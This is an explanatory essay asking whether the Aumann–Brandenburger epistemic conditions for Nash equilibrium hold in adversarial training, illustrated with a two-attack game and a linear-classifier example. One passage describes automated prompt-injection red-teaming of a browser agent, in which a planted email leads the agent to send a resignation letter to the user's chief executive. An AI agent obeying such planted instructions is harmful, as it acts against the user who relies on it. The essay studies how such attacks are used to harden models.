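# Do the Aumann–Brandenburger conditions for Nash equilibrium hold in adversarial training?

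## Adversarial training as a game between a defender and an attacker

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs that make the current model fail, train the model to behave correctly on them, and then search again, because the updated model may fail on different inputs. The model being trained is the *defender*. The *attacker* is whatever performs the search, sometimes a short calculation and sometimes another large model.

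Each side's success depends on what the other does, so researchers often describe adversarial training as a game. They often expect it to end in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to find the best attack on the model, train against it, and continue "until we reach equilibrium". It is less obvious why the process should reach one. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) offers one possible reason by working out what players must know about each other for their expectations to form an equilibrium.

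### What the attacks look like

The method became practical with image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, each in the direction that raised an image-recognition network's error. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels from the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

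The calculation was fast enough to repeat throughout training, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new attacks against the latest version of a network. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of handwritten digits. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Goodfellow's team wrote that one can see the procedure as "learning to play an adversarial game".

With language models, the attack is a piece of text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that reads web pages and email in a user's browser and acts for the user. OpenAI trained a second language model to write prompt injections, instructions planted in material the agent will read, and rewarded it when they succeeded. One of these was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user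 later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trains updated agents against such attacks, prioritizing those that currently work, and continues to search for new ones.

### Players, actions and payoffs

Defining adversarial training as a game requires specifying the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) define such a game for a simple classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The attacker chooses a rule that assigns a small change, within a fixed size limit, to every example in the data. The defender chooses a model. The attacker's payoff is the model's average loss (a numerical measure of its errors) on the changed examples, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that loss.

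A *zero-sum game* is one in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A *best response* is an action that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. Balcan and colleagues describe adversarial training as a zero-sum game in which the players take turns to best-respond, the attacker to the latest model and the defender to the latest attack. Practical training only approximates this, because neither the search for attacks nor the training of the model finds the exact optimum. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses the same contest as a single objective, with the attacker's maximisation nested inside the defender's minimisation.

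The zero-sum label fits language models less well. In the training that OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes, the attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn theirs for both resisting the attack and completing their original task. A defender that ignores the planted email but gets the out-of-office reply wrong loses reward that the attacker does not gain. If only the success of the attack counts, the attacker can score the share of attacks that succeed and the defender the share that fail, and the two scores always add up to one. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, notes that results about zero-sum games carry over to games with any constant sum.

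### A game with two attacks

A game with two possible attacks, A and B, is enough to show most of what matters. The defender chooses one attack to harden against, and the attacker chooses one to use. The attack succeeds if their choices differ. If it succeeds, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. If it fails, both get 0. The table gives the attacker's payoff.

| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
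|---|---|---|
| Defender hardens against A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender hardens against B | 1 | 0 |

A *pure strategy* is a single definite action, such as "harden against A". No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here. If the defender hardens against A, the attacker prefers B. The defender then prefers to harden against B, so the attacker switches back to A, and the cycle repeats.

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the defender hardens against A with probability p and against B otherwise. Attack A then succeeds with probability 1 − p and attack B with probability p. The defender's worst case is the larger of these probabilities, which is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/2. Similarly, suppose the attacker uses A with probability q and B otherwise. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − q against a defender hardened against A, and with probability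 q against one hardened against B. The attacker's guaranteed success rate is the smaller of these, which is largest at q = 1/2. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, teach equalising payoffs as a general way to solve small games.

Both half-and-half strategies are *maximin strategies*, meaning that each gives its player the highest possible worst-case payoff. A player can choose one without any belief about the opponent. The *value* of the game, the payoff each side can guarantee, is 1/2 for the attacker and −1/2 for the defender. The two strategies also form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each is a best response to the other, because every choice against a half-and-half opponent yields the same expected payoff. There is no other equilibrium. If p were above 1/2, the attacker's only best response would be B, but the defender's only best response to B is to harden against B, which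 makes p zero.

The players have only a weak reason to stick to their equilibrium strategies, though. Suppose the attacker uses A 80% of the time. A defender who mixes evenly still suffers a success rate of 50%, but one who knows the attacker's habit can harden against A and cut the rate to 20%. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, trace this worry to a 1956 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. A maximin strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, but they write that it is much less clear why a player who may be facing a naive opponent should stick to it.

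So a player who wants more than the guaranteed payoff has to rely on beliefs about the other player. A *conjecture* is a player's probability distribution over what the other player will do, and a player is *rational* if they choose an action that maximises their expected payoff given that conjecture. Rationality in this sense doesn't require the conjecture to be correct. A defender who is sure that attack A is coming, and hardens against A, is rational even if the attacker has already settled on B.

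Conjectures also allow a different reading of mixed strategies, which Aumann and Brandenburger adopt. Each player picks a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it. For example, the defender may have hardened the model against A, while the attacker, who cannot tell, considers hardening against A and hardening against B equally likely. This reading suits adversarial training rather well, since a training run normally produces one definite model. The equilibrium then depends on what the two sides expect of each other, so nobody could identify it by inspecting only the finished model.

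### Who moves first, and who sees it

The table leaves out the order of play and treats the choices as simultaneous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that this is an assumption about what the players know, so one player may choose a week after the other, as long as the later player has not learned the earlier choice. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that adversarial training in its standard formulation is sequential, because the first player picks a classifier and the second sees it before picking the attack.

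With pure strategies this settles the two-attack game completely. An attacker who sees what the defender hardened against uses the other attack and always succeeds. An attacker who has to choose first, in full view of the defender, always fails. Write u(d, a) for the attacker's payoff when the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a. Then

max over a of min over d of u(d, a) = 0

min over d of max over a of u(d, a) = 1

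The first line is the attacker's payoff from moving first, and the second is its payoff from moving second. In every zero-sum game, the first quantity (max-min) is at most the second (min-max). For any d and a, the least the attacker could get with a is no more than u(d, a), which is no more than the most the attacker could get against d. The inequality follows when a and d are each player's best opening choice.

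John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that max-min and min-max are equal in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, provided the players may use mixed strategies. This common value is called the value of the game. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) derives the theorem in a few lines from John Nash's later result that every finite game has an equilibrium. Take an equilibrium in which the attacker's payoff is v. The attacker cannot get more than v against the defender's equilibrium strategy, so min-max is at most v. The defender cannot push the attacker's payoff below v against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so max-min is at least v. Since max-min never exceeds min-max, both equal v. The argument also shows that the Nash equilibria of such a game are exactly the pairs of maximin strategies.

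The theorem depends on both finiteness and mixing. A neural network's parameters vary continuously, however, and a developer usually wants one setting of them rather than a random mixture. Jin and colleagues point out that in such games the result generally depends on who moves first, and a pure equilibrium may not exist. Their example is the payoff sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimize it and the other chooses y to maximize it. Whichever number one player picks, the other can respond by moving the payoff to its own preferred extreme, so no pair of numbers is optimal for both. If the players move in order, a solution does exist under mild conditions. The first player makes the choice that does best against the second player's optimal response, but the result need not be a Nash equilibrium.

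Game theorists call the ordered version a Stackelberg game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a leader who commits to a course of action and cannot back out, and a follower who sees the commitment before acting. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which differs from choosing a pure strategy at random and then revealing it. For example, a developer might have two models, each hardened against a different one of two attacks, and announce that a fair coin toss will decide which model handles each request. An attacker who knows the odds but not the result of the toss succeeds half the time. If the developer instead tosses the coin once and releases the chosen model for anyone to examine, the attacker succeeds every time, so the randomization doesn't help.

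Conitzer notes that in zero-sum games, the best mixed strategies to commit to are the maximin strategies, and therefore also the Nash strategies, so committing first neither helps nor hurts. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026), a study of firms competing for passengers, uses the same classic result that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy cannot get more than the minimax value. Commitment can help when payoffs are not zero-sum. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player who gets 1 in simultaneous play can get almost 2.5 by committing to the right mixture, so the extra reward for finishing the task in OpenAI's setup could affect the value of commitment.

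In practice, adversarial training alternates which player moves second. The attacker searches for attacks against a fixed model, and the defender then trains the model on those fixed attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that their training step does not account for how the attacker will react when the model's parameters change. In the two-attack game, players who alternate like this using pure strategies cycle through the payoff table forever, even though the game has an equilibrium that both could find with simple algebra. Once the developer releases a model, anyone who can probe it at length always moves second.

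A defender that needs only the guarantee can ignore beliefs, provided it can find its maximin strategy. Predicting that both sides will end up in equilibrium also requires each side's conjecture about the other to make sense in light of the other side's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that, for two players, it is enough that both know the payoff functions, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures. Do a classifier and the procedure that attacks it, or a browser agent and the language model trained to hijack it, know that much about each other?

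## What the Aumann–Brandenburger theorem requires and what it delivers

The 1995 paper contains two results about two-player games. The Preliminary Observation is about what the players actually do, while Theorem A, the better-known result, is only about what they expect each other to do. The two-attack game is a counterexample to a popular version of the theorem, which assumes only that both players are rational and that each knows the other is.

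### Players who know each other's choices

Aumann and Brandenburger begin with the Preliminary Observation that if each player is rational, knows their own payoff function, and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows because a rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best response to them, and choices that are best responses to each other are a Nash equilibrium by definition.

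Neither player has to know that the other is rational. In the paper's example, Rowena and Colin each get 2 if both play C, 1 if both play D, and nothing otherwise. Both play D, and each knows that the other will. But Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational, meaning that he considers her equally likely to play C or D and plays D even though, by his own estimate, C would earn him 1 on average and D only 1/2. Her doubt about his rationality makes no difference because she is right about his action, and the two are at an equilibrium.

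In the two-attack game, where an attack succeeds if the defender hardened against the other one, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The conditions of the Preliminary Observation therefore can't all hold for definite choices, because if the defender and the attacker each knew the other's choice, one of them would be choosing badly. The result also covers players who randomize on purpose, in which case each must know the other's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A defender and an attacker who each choose by tossing a fair coin, and both know this, meet the conditions.

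### Types, states and what "know" means

Players usually don't know each other's choices, so we need a way to write down what each believes, including about the other's beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger use a device that John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each player has a set of possible *types*. A type specifies an action, a payoff function, and a probability distribution over the other player's types. A *state* is a list with one type for each player. Because the other player's types also specify beliefs, a single type determines what a player believes, what the player believes the other believes, and so on without end.

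A player's conjecture follows from these probabilities by addition. If a defender assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 to two types of attacker that use attack A, and 0.2 to a type that uses attack B, the defender's conjecture is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

In the paper, a player *knows* something if they assign it probability 1. This is weaker than everyday knowledge, because a player can be certain of something false. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that this makes the theorem stronger, because if certainty is enough to produce an equilibrium, knowledge that rules out error is enough too.

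Aumann and Brandenburger treat types as a language for describing actions and beliefs, not as a theory of how players think. They don't assume that a belief causes an action. The player "does *a*, and believes *b*", and the theorem concerns only whether these fit together. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, also treat types as a modelling device, but they want the underlying beliefs to be ones that could in principle be elicited, for example by offering the player bets. That standard is awkward to apply when the player is a short program that computes gradients.

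### Theorem A and its proof

Theorem A applies to two-player games. Suppose that, at some state, both players know the two payoff functions, the two conjectures, and that both players are rational. Then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, in which the defender's mixed strategy is the attacker's conjecture about the defender, and the attacker's mixed strategy is the defender's conjecture about the attacker.

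In the proof below, α denotes the defender's conjecture, a probability distribution over attacks, and δ denotes the attacker's conjecture, a distribution over the defender's options.

1. Take any attack *a* to which α gives positive probability.
2. The defender is certain of three things: the attacker is rational, the attacker's conjecture is δ, and the attacker has a particular payoff function.
3. An event with positive probability must overlap with events that are certain. So there is at least one possible type of attacker that uses *a*, is rational, holds the conjecture δ and has that payoff function.
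4. Since this type is rational, *a* maximizes its expected payoff against δ. Whether *a* does so depends only on the payoff function and on δ, so *a* is a best response to δ.
5. The same goes for every attack that α gives positive probability. A mixture of best responses is itself a best response, so α is a best response to δ.
6. Exchanging the players' roles shows that δ is a best response to α.

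The theorem does not require payoffs to be zero-sum, so it also covers training in which the defender earns an extra reward for finishing its task.

The proof requires α and δ to be the players' actual conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger derive this from the assumption that players can't be mistaken about their own beliefs. In Dekel and Siniscalchi's version, players have no beliefs about their own beliefs, so this has to be a separate assumption.

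### Why mutual knowledge of rationality is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that common knowledge of rationality is either necessary or sufficient for Nash equilibrium. Aumann wrote in 1987 that common knowledge "underlies all of game theory", but withdrew the remark in the 1995 paper. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than mutual knowledge, but common knowledge of only rationality and the payoffs is still not enough for Nash equilibrium.

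Four types are enough to show it in the two-attack game. Each is certain which type it faces.

| Type | Action | Certain of facing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender dA | Hardens against A | tA |
| Defender dB | Hardens against B | tB |
| Attacker tA | Uses A | dB |
| Attacker tB | Uses B | dA |

All four types are rational. Defender dA expects attack A and hardens against it, while dB expects B and hardens against that. Attacker tA expects a model hardened against B and so uses A, while tB expects one hardened against A and uses B. The example has no irrational types, so rationality is common knowledge. The payoffs are also common knowledge.

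Suppose that the true state is (dA, tB), where the attacker uses B and the attack succeeds. The defender conjectures that the attacker will use A, and the attacker conjectures that the defender has hardened against A. Read as strategies, these conjectures are "harden against A" and "use A", which is not an equilibrium, because an attacker facing a model hardened against A does better with B.

The condition requiring knowledge of the conjectures fails. The defender is certain it faces tA, who expects a model hardened against B, but the real attacker is tB, who expects a model hardened against A. So the defender is wrong about the attacker's action because it is wrong about what the attacker expects. The attacker makes no mistake, because it knows what the defender has done and what the defender believes.

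The other three states are no better, since in each one exactly one player is wrong about the other and loses. The reasons for acting are circular, since dA's choice makes sense because of tA, tA's because of dB, dB's because of tB, and tB's because of dA. This cycle is in the players' reasoning, and alternating best responses follow it in reverse.

Common knowledge of rationality does guarantee *rationalizability*, a much weaker property. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the opponent will do, and that belief includes only actions that can be justified in the same way. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, restate a 1987 result of Brandenburger and Dekel that the rationalizable actions are exactly those that players can take when rationality is common knowledge. In the two-attack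 game, common knowledge of rationality rules out no actions, because the circle above justifies every action of both players.

Halpern and Moses also set out a result that may be one source of the confusion. For any Nash equilibrium, one can construct a model of the players' beliefs in which they play that equilibrium and rationality is common knowledge. The same equilibrium can also occur in models where rationality is not common knowledge, so the result is consistent with the 1995 theorem.

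### Tight, but not necessary

Aumann and Brandenburger call their results tight, meaning that one can't drop any of the conditions or weaken them much. They add that the conclusion can fail when both players are rational but don't know that about each other, or when each knows only their own payoffs.

Small changes to the state (dA, tB) in the two-attack game give such examples. The attacker still knows everything relevant about the defender and uses B, and the defender still expects A, but the defender could reach that expectation through a different mistake. It might know that the attacker expects a model hardened against A, but believe that the attacker receives a payoff for using A whether or not the attack works. Then the defender's only error is about payoffs. Or it might be right about the payoffs and the attacker's conjecture, but believe the attacker is a fixed script that always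 sends A. Then its only error is about rationality. The conjectures are the same in all these cases, and they never form an equilibrium.

Tightness means that equilibrium isn't guaranteed if a condition is missing. It can still occur, since players can "blunder into a Nash equilibrium" by accident, in the paper's phrase, without knowing much about anything. So if a classifier and its attacker don't satisfy the conditions, we have one less reason to expect equilibrium, but they might reach it some other way. Dekel and Siniscalchi think learning may be a more convincing justification for Nash equilibrium than reasoning about beliefs.

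Mutual knowledge of rationality is a necessary condition in one sense. According to a footnote in the 1995 paper, if both players in a two-player game know the payoff functions and the conjectures, then rationality is mutual knowledge *if and only if* the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium implies mutual knowledge of rationality here because every action that the defender expects from the attacker is a best response to what the attacker believes. A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs and beliefs can therefore be certain that the attacker is acting rationally, and the attacker can reason likewise about the defender. Aumann and Brandenburger say that they gave this result little emphasis partly because mutual knowledge of rationality is weaker than common knowledge, and so less appealing as a conclusion.

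The equivalence could be quite useful for adversarial training. Suppose we had somehow established that each side knows the other's payoffs and expectations. If those expectations were not an equilibrium, at least one side would not be certain that the other is rational, even if both were doing the best they could.

### Equilibrium in conjectures and equilibrium in play

Theorem A delivers an equilibrium in conjectures. It is easy to read this as a prediction about behaviour, and that would be a mistake.

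Suppose there are two types of defender, one for each way of hardening the model, and two types of attacker, one for each attack. Every type thinks the opponent is equally likely to be either type, so every conjecture gives each of the opponent's options a probability of one half. Both of a player's own options then have the same expected payoff, so each player is rational, and everyone knows that both players are rational. The theorem's conditions hold at every state, and the conjectures form the game's only equilibrium.

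Suppose the true state is the one where the defender has hardened against A and the attacker uses B. Neither player randomizes. The attack is certain to succeed, and the defender would have done better to harden against B. The actions themselves are not an equilibrium, even though all the conditions hold.

The same thing can happen when the players want to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coordination game with the same payoffs as Rowena and Colin's. It has a mixed equilibrium in which each player thinks the other will choose the better-paying option with probability 1/3. Both are then indifferent, so Ann may pick the option that could pay 2 while Bob picks the one that could pay 1. They both get nothing, yet every condition of the theorem holds. The encyclopedia concludes that the theorem does not characterize equilibrium play. Dekel and Siniscalchi regard the distinction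 between equilibrium in beliefs and equilibrium in play as one of the main insights of this literature, and recommend treating Nash equilibrium as a property of the players' beliefs.

When a developer releases a single model, an attacker's uncertainty before release can be exactly what equilibrium requires. Once somebody has tried both attacks, that uncertainty is gone and the conjectures no longer form an equilibrium.

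For the players' actual play, and not just their conjectures, to form an equilibrium, the conditions of the Preliminary Observation are needed. Each player must be right about the other's actual choice or, if the players randomize deliberately, about the other's actual probabilities. When they randomize, both players must be right, because a defender who knows that the attacker mixes evenly can still rationally harden against A every time. The defender's probability of hardening against A has to be one-half only if the attacker knows the defender's probabilities and mixing evenly is still optimal for the attacker given them.

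### How could a player know what the other expects?

A player could learn about rationality and payoffs from the rules of the game, but knowledge of the other player's conjecture is harder to get. Aumann and Brandenburger concede that this assumption looks strong, and give an example of how it might hold. A car salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and a buyer who knows those statistics knows what he expects of her. He may not know that she knows, in which case his conjecture is not common knowledge, but Theorem A doesn't require it to be.

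They are careful not to "make too much of it", and that caution seems right. The story explains how the buyer knows the salesman's conjecture but not how the salesman would come to know hers, and the theorem requires both. It also assumes that the buyer belongs to a large population whose past behaviour is a good guide to the present. An attacker who adapts to the latest model fits this assumption poorly, because data on earlier attackers go out of date as soon as the model changes.

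The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a more basic objection, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Tan and Werlang. Players in a simultaneous game are supposed to choose without knowing what the others will do, so assuming that their beliefs about each other are correct seems to go against the idea of the game. A shared history or culture can sometimes supply that knowledge, particularly in coordination games, as when drivers know which side of the road other drivers will use. It is less clear what would supply it to opponents who each gain from being unpredictable.

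Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that equilibrium cannot come from strategic reasoning alone. In their view, the theorem's assumptions describe what equilibrium involves, "rationality plus correct beliefs", but are too strong to be a reason to expect it. Adversarial training may be unusual because a developer can inspect and copy both players and give one direct access to the other. Whether developers give the players the right kind of access is an empirical question.

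### Three or more players

Theorem B, which covers three or more players, has stronger requirements. It assumes that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have different information. The payoff functions and the players' rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be *common* knowledge. Under these conditions, all the other players hold the same conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Theorem B would apply to a set-up with one attacker and several defenders if each defender counts as a separate player.

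The extra conditions are needed partly because two players might disagree about what a third will do, and partly because a player's conjecture now covers the combination of the others' actions, which the player may expect to be correlated. One of the paper's examples adds a third player, Matt, to a game in which Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if their choices match. Matt can take a safe payoff of 2, or a bet that pays 3 if the choices match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails with equal probability, independently of each other, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt should refuse it.

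But suppose Matt believes the coins will match three times out of four. He can believe this and still think each coin, taken by itself, is equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is then worth 2.25, so he takes it. Aumann and Brandenburger construct the beliefs so that there is a common prior, rationality is common knowledge, the players agree about each individual, and everyone knows everyone's full conjecture. The conjectures about individuals still don't form an equilibrium, since Matt's bet is a mistake against two independent coins. The example lacks common knowledge of the conjectures, and Aumann and Brandenburger note that adding any finite number of further levels of knowledge would not be enough to guarantee an equilibrium.

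Aumann and Brandenburger also mention that mutual knowledge alone is enough if one assumes outright that the players share the same beliefs about each individual's choice and treat the others' choices as independent. They find the independence assumption dubious as a starting point.

Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that in games of complete information, where everybody knows the payoffs and knows that everybody does, the 1995 conditions also imply common knowledge of rationality when conjectures are common knowledge. One can see why from Theorem B. Every action that anyone expects is a best response to one of these commonly known conjectures, so no player can suspect another of acting irrationally at any level of reasoning.

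### Earlier and later versions

In 1988, Tan and Werlang proved a two-player result that assumed common knowledge of the payoffs, the conjectures and rationality. Theorem A requires only mutual knowledge of all three. Later work mostly weakens the requirements further. In *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, Brandl and Brandt (2023) name three such papers, though they do rather different things.

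Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaces the common prior with a weaker condition called action-consistency, and also weakens the common-knowledge requirements. Action-consistency requires a single probability distribution that agrees with each player's beliefs about *actions*, averaged over that player's types. The players may still disagree about each other's beliefs. Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, go further by imposing conditions on only some pairs of players, without requiring mutual belief in rationality across the whole group. This helps with large groups, but not with a game between one defender and one attacker, which has only one pair.

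Aumann and Drèze (2008) showed that if two players in a zero-sum game have a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, the only payoff either can expect is the value of the game. *Weakly rational expectations* (Hellman 2013) reaches the same conclusion about payoffs from action-consistency, provided that every type that occurs in a state with positive probability under the shared distribution is rational. This result does not require rationality to be mutual knowledge, and neither does a different argument for equilibrium play in zero-sum games by Brandl and Brandt (2026).

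The two-attack game shows how much the common prior contributes. Suppose the players have a common prior and every type with positive probability is rational, which makes rationality common knowledge. A rational defender puts the attack's chance of success at 1/2 or less, because it can harden against whichever attack it thinks more likely. A rational attacker puts that chance at 1/2 or more, because it can use whichever attack it thinks the model less likely to resist. Both players' estimates must average to the same overall chance under the common prior, so that chance is exactly 1/2. Every type's estimate must then also be 1/2, so every conjecture must be half-and-half.

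So in this game, a common prior and common knowledge of rationality are enough for an equilibrium in conjectures. The popular version requires only mutual knowledge of rationality, which would not be enough even with a common prior, because a type further along the chain of beliefs could still be irrational. The argument does not apply to the four types because they have no common prior. At every state the defender is certain that the attack will fail and the attacker is certain that it will succeed, and no common prior could produce both beliefs. Hellman calls the common prior a conceptually demanding assumption and notes that small changes in beliefs can destroy it. There is no obvious reason why a defender and an attacker that learn from different data, towards different objectives, would satisfy it.

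### Putting the conditions to a training procedure

To apply the theorem to adversarial training, one has to decide what counts as a belief. One can treat the model that a gradient attack optimizes against as the attack's conjecture. A defender trained on a fixed batch of attacks behaves like a player who is certain that those attacks are coming. This reading fits the 1995 paper, which requires actions and beliefs to be consistent with each other, however they were produced. Knowledge of the *other* side's conjecture is harder to translate. At the least, something in the procedure must correctly represent what the opponent is optimizing against.

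The order of moves also matters. If the attacker sees the finished model before it acts, its strategy is a *response rule*, which specifies an attack for each model it might face, and the defender's conjecture has to be about that rule. In the two-attack game, the attacker's best rule is to use whichever attack the defender didn't harden against. A defender who expects this rule knows that it will lose either way, so both of its options are best responses, and each forms an equilibrium with the rule. A defender who has only seen attack A, and expects A again whatever it does, is wrong about the rule, because A is only the attacker's response to one of the two possible models.

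Four questions then apply to any pair of defender and attacker:

- Does each side know both payoff functions?
- Is each side rational, and does the other side know this?
- Does each side know what the other expects of it?
- Does each side's conjecture match what the other side actually does, including how it would respond to a different choice?

If the answers to the first three questions are yes, Theorem A guarantees that the two sides' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. If the answer to the fourth is yes, and both sides are rational and know their own payoffs, then their actual choices form an equilibrium, regardless of the answers about mutual knowledge.

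## A linear classifier that always answers the last attack

Balcan and colleagues study a game whose defender is a linear classifier, so the best attack has an exact formula. Unlike the two-attack game, this game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but alternating best responses can still fail to reach it.

### The loss, the budget and the best attack

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a list of numerical features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Balcan and colleagues assume that feature i averages +μᵢ when the label is +1 and −μᵢ when it is −1, and that the features are independent once the label is fixed.

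The attacker can change every feature of every example by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. Its payoff is

E[max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and δ the attacker's change. The first part is the hinge loss. It is zero if the correct label gets a score of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score falls below that. The second part is *regularization*, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. The defender's payoff is the negative of the whole expression.

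For given weights w, the worst-case attack is δ = −yε sign(w). It shifts each feature with a nonzero weight by the full budget ε in the direction that lowers the correct label's score, and doesn't change the other features. The formula doesn't contain x, so all examples with the same label get the same shift.

A feature is *robust* if its average is larger in magnitude than the budget (|μᵢ| > ε). Otherwise it is *non-robust*, and an attack can move its average to or past zero. This definition considers only averages. Balcan and colleagues point out that a feature can count as robust even though an attack could make its distributions for the two labels almost coincide.

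### One feature by hand

Suppose a non-robust feature averages 0.01 for the label +1 and −0.01 for the label −1, and an attack can change it by up to 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the worst-case attack subtracts 0.02 when the label is +1 and adds 0.02 when it is −1, so the averages become −0.01 and 0.01. The feature now points to the wrong label, so a defender that trains on these examples gives it a negative weight. The next attack then shifts the original averages the other way, to 0.03 and −0.03. The feature points to the right label again, three times as strongly as in the original data, so the defender makes the weight positive. The following attack takes the averages back to −0.01 and 0.01.

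Suppose this is the only feature and λ is 0.01. As long as every score stays below 1, the loss is 1 − wm + 0.005w², where m is the feature's average for the label +1 after the attack. The loss is lowest when w is m/λ, or 100m. The table starts with a classifier trained on clean data.

| Average in training | Best weight | Loss in training | Loss against the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no attack) | 1 | 0.995 | 1.015 |
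| −0.01 | −1 | 0.995 | 1.035 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.955 | 1.075 |
| −0.01 | −1 | 0.995 | 1.035 |

From the second row on, the weight alternates between −1 and 3 forever. A weight of zero would give a loss of 1 against every attack. The defender's loss is always below 1 in training and above 1 against the next attack. The weight of 3 gives the lowest training loss and the highest loss against the next attack.

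### When the weights never settle

Balcan and colleagues prove in general that the weight on a non-robust feature cannot have the same nonzero sign in two successive rounds. Training could still converge if the non-robust weights shrank towards zero as they switched sign. Balcan and colleagues' non-convergence theorem gives conditions that rule this out.

The theorem concerns data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and many non-robust features that are each weakly related to the label. The budget must be more than twice the average of every non-robust feature. An attacked feature then carries a stronger signal than the clean one did, even when it points the wrong way. The variances must be bounded, and the number of non-robust features and λ must both be large enough. If σ is an upper bound on the features' standard deviations, and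 is at least 1, it is sufficient that

p < 1 − ½(σ/M + λ/(2M²)) − ½σ√(2/λ)

where M is the square root of the sum of the squared non-robust averages. Adding features of similar strength makes M larger, and the middle term fades away. The last term does not, so λ has to exceed σ²/(2(1 − p)²). With p = 0.7 and σ = 1, that is about 5.6, which is a lot of regularization.

Under these conditions, at least a fixed share of the squared weight stays on non-robust features in every round, and the total weight cannot shrink to zero. The non-robust weights never keep their signs from one round to the next, so the classifier changes by at least their combined size each round. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the one-feature example cycles even with λ at only 0.01.

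### The equilibrium that alternation misses

The attacker could end the cycle by shifting the feature less. If it subtracts 0.01 instead of 0.02 when the label is +1, and adds 0.01 when the label is −1, the feature averages zero for both labels and the defender's best weight is zero. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker uses its full budget on the robust features but shifts each non-robust feature only far enough to bring its average to zero.

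When the classifier gives the feature zero weight, shifting the feature doesn't change the classifier's output. Every shift is therefore a best response for the attacker, including the one that makes the feature's average zero. In the one-feature example, zero weight is the defender's best response only if that average is zero, so the equilibrium depends on the attacker choosing a shift it has no reason to prefer. The half-and-half mixtures in the two-attack game had the same weakness.

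Alternating training can even leave this equilibrium. Suppose the defender begins with a weight of zero. The worst-case formula then does not change the feature, so its average is still 0.01. The defender's best weight is therefore 1, and the cycle in the table begins.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that all equilibria of the game have the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. The attacks may differ, since no attack within the budget makes a difference to an example far enough from the decision boundary. If the attacker's payoff is slightly different, the game may have no pure equilibrium.

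### True when formed, false when used

The alternating players satisfy several of the conditions in the 1995 theorem. Both use the same loss with opposite signs, so the payoffs are not hidden. In the mathematical version of the game, each player optimizes exactly, which makes it rational given its conjecture.

The defender's conjecture is the attack it last trained on, and the attacker's is the set of weights it last saw. When the defender retrains, it is right about the current attack but makes the attacker's conjecture false, and the attacker's reply then reverses which of them is right. If both were right at once, their choices would be an equilibrium by Aumann and Brandenburger's Preliminary Observation.

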